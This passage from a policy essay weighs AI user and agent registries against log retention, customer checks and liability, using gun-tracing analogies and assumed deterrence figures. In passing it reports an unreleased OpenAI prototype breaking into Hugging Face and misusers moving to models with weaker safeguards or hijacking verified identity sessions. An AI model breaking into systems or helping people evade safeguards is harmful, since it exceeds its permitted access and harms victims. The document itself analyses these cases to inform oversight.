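For ordinary criminals, suppose that 60% of misuse runs through hosted systems whose users a registry covers, that the record leads 20% of those users to stop using them, and that half of the people who stop don't switch to an unregistered system:

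0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 6%

The 20% figure may be too high. Denmark's DNA database reduced reoffending by at most 42%, even though it identifies people far more reliably than an account name does.

The estimate is sensitive to each assumption. If the registry covered only 30% of misuse, the reduction would be 3%. If the record deterred 40% of covered users, it would be 12%. The share of deterred criminals who could switch to a good enough private model could matter most, because it is likely to change as downloadable models catch up. If that share were 90%, the reduction would fall to 1.2%. In a pessimistic case, where the registry covered 30% of misuse, deterred 10% of covered users, and 10% of those deterred could not switch, the reduction would be 0.3%. In an optimistic case, with values of 80%, 40% and 80%, it would be about 26%.

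Misusers do switch when one system becomes harder to use. Anthropic reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable and gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. A registry that covered all the large providers would still cover people who switched between them, but not those who moved to a private model or an uncooperative foreign service.

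The same formula gives very different results for other groups, again with assumed values.

| Group | Covered | Reduction among those covered | Not displaced | Overall reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless firms | 90% | 30% | 90% | 24% |
| Suppliers of access to misusers | 50% | 40% | 60% | 12% |
| Ordinary criminals | 60% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| States | 40% | 5% | 20% | 0.4% |

A registry would make careless firms more careful, since they don't intend harm. A retailer that expects complaints to reach it might limit how often its agent visits a website. It also has little reason to give up a convenient hosted model just to avoid being named.

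Suppliers include companies that host models, build apps on them or resell access. Lawful suppliers resemble gun dealers because they have a business to lose. The 40% is close to the fall in new crime guns after pressure on dealers in Milwaukee and Chicago. Criminal resellers wouldn't register. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly passed customers' requests to a different model, and stole those customers' Claude logins to sell to other resellers. The 12% is also a reduction in supply, so misuse would fall by less if customers found another source, as some gun buyers presumably did.

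Registries would deter states least, because states can produce convincing identity documents, run their own models and protect their hackers from arrest. Ansari rates 20 ways of governing deployed models, including customer identification, and finds none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Naming the state behind an attack may still help diplomats and warn potential victims, even if nobody goes to prison.

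Averaging across the four groups would be misleading without knowing how much harm each causes. A large reduction in nuisance from careless firms could matter less than a small reduction in attacks on hospitals.

Governments would also find it hard to tell whether a registry had worked. Before the planned launch of China's system in the third quarter of 2026, He and colleagues, some of whom belong to the bodies that run it, committed not to treat a low number of traces as a success. Few traces could mean that the system deters misuse, that it is too new, or that it has too few users to have attracted serious misuse. An AI company could run a better test by copying the Los Angeles experiment with gun buyers. It could remind a random half of new customers that investigators can trace their sessions, then compare how many accounts in each half it later bans. But warned customers might hide their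 misuse better, so the company would also need to check whether victims reported less harm.

### How soon does misuse follow release?

Dealers record a gun's sale when it happens, and police need that record after a crime, so the gun's time-to-crime determines how long the record has to last. The closest equivalent for AI is the time from a model's release to its misuse. Misuse can happen before release or at any point in the model's commercial life. OpenAI's prototype had not been released when it broke into Hugging Face. At the other extreme, nearly all the misusers in Anthropic's September report used models weaker than Anthropic's best.

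This interval matters for a model registry because a developer would have to register a model before testing it with dangerous abilities switched on, and the registry would have to keep the entry for as long as anyone had a copy of the model. It matters much less for account logs because a provider creates the log entry during the misuse and has to keep it only until someone notices the harm and asks for it.

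That delay varies widely. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion a week after it ended. According to Anthropic, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks, so the earliest requests would have been about three weeks old even if the owner had noticed on the last day. Philadelphia police learned of the false tip after 81 days.

Providers usually keep logs for about as long as these delays. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Ansari reports that Google keeps its equivalent logs for 90 days as standard and for 60 days under special terms for some powerful models. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months and give authorities access on request, but most chatbots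 and agents aren't in that category.

Suppose that half of all requests for logs arrive within 45 days of the misuse, half of the rest within the next 45 days, and so on. If logs are kept for T days, the share of requests that arrive in time is then 1 − 2^(−T/45).

| Logs kept for | Share of requests the provider can answer |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 37% |
| 90 days | 75% |
| 180 days | 94% |
| 365 days | 99.6% |

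Under this assumption, extending retention from 30 to 90 days doubles the share, while extending it from six months to a year adds only about six percentage points. If the record link in the careless retailer case were 37% instead of 80%, the chance of finding the retailer would fall from 32% to 15%. Keeping records for a few months therefore seems a reasonable target, though tracing a spy who stays hidden for a year would require keeping them longer.

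Providers don't have to keep everything for that long. US investigators can require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable once, while they seek a court order, so the provider only needs to keep logs until investigators make that request. If the agent signs its requests, the provider can also delete the text of a conversation sooner, because a record of signatures, times and accounts is enough to find the customer. But the provider needs the text, or something derived from it, to search for a canary.

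AI providers are moving towards keeping data for less time, at least for large customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that the company began keeping data for 30 days with Claude Fable 5, because the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, objected. A new arrangement will let them store the data in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's automated systems will look for misuse and send any warnings to the customer. Until this is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with no data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, in which OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert.

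Both arrangements protect confidential data and can help a company discover that someone has stolen its key. But if the company caused the harm, it would hold the most detailed evidence against itself. Large banks are unlikely to run romance scams, so the risk is mainly with careless firms. A court could order such a firm to hand over its logs, but that would help only if the firm had kept them. Regulators could let customers store their own logs on condition that they couldn't delete them early.

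### What would a registry add to the alternatives?

Investigators can already ask AI companies for account records without a registry. Ansari finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all identify their API customers and can trace those customers' requests, although their checks are weaker than those of banks. A public directory of emergency contacts, which might have helped Hugging Face, would speed up requests for records. It would add little for OpenAI, which is easy to find, but more for a small company that hosts open-weight models under an obscure name. The directory wouldn't need to name any users, so it would avoid most of the privacy problems of a registry of people.

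Customer checks would make it harder for criminals to hide their identities, which is their main protection against tracing. American banks must form a "reasonable belief" that they know each customer's true identity, and US guidance recommends that companies selling made-to-order DNA verify that buyers are legitimate scientists. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that AI developers could run similar checks on people seeking access to models with both beneficial and dangerous uses. Limiting checks to those models would spare most ordinary users, but it would also miss criminals such as romance scammers, who don't need such models.

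Criminals can get around even good identity checks. Anthropic describes a group that lured people to copies of websites' identity-verification pages. The victims completed the real check through the copy, and the group took over the verified session. The account was then in the real name of an innocent person.

A registry could add a shared list of banned people, so that a fraudster couldn't move from one company to the next. The list would also make mistakes more serious, because a person who was wrongly listed, or whose identity had been stolen, could lose access everywhere. The Chinese system can cut off all of one person's agents without revealing who that person is. He et al. acknowledge that the system's rules on appeals aren't settled.

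Liability would give companies their own reasons to check customers and keep logs. Guns offer little evidence of how well this would work, because in 2005 Congress protected American gun makers and dealers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. *How to Count AIs* argues that courts can't assess whether a person was negligent until someone has identified the AI that acted and tied it to a human. An agent registry that victims can use could provide that link.

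In China's system, a defrauded customer can't directly find out which operator to sue. The police ministry knows who each person is, and a separate government body, the State Information Center, knows which agents belong to each coded identity. Only a legal authority that compels both to disclose their records can link the two, so the customer must first persuade the authorities to act. This protects operators from harassment but makes small claims hard to pursue.

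If a hosting company were liable for failing to check its customers, a victim could sue it without knowing who ran the agent, and the company would have a reason to find that person. The victim would then need a registry mainly when the company was hard to find or had no legal representative in the country.
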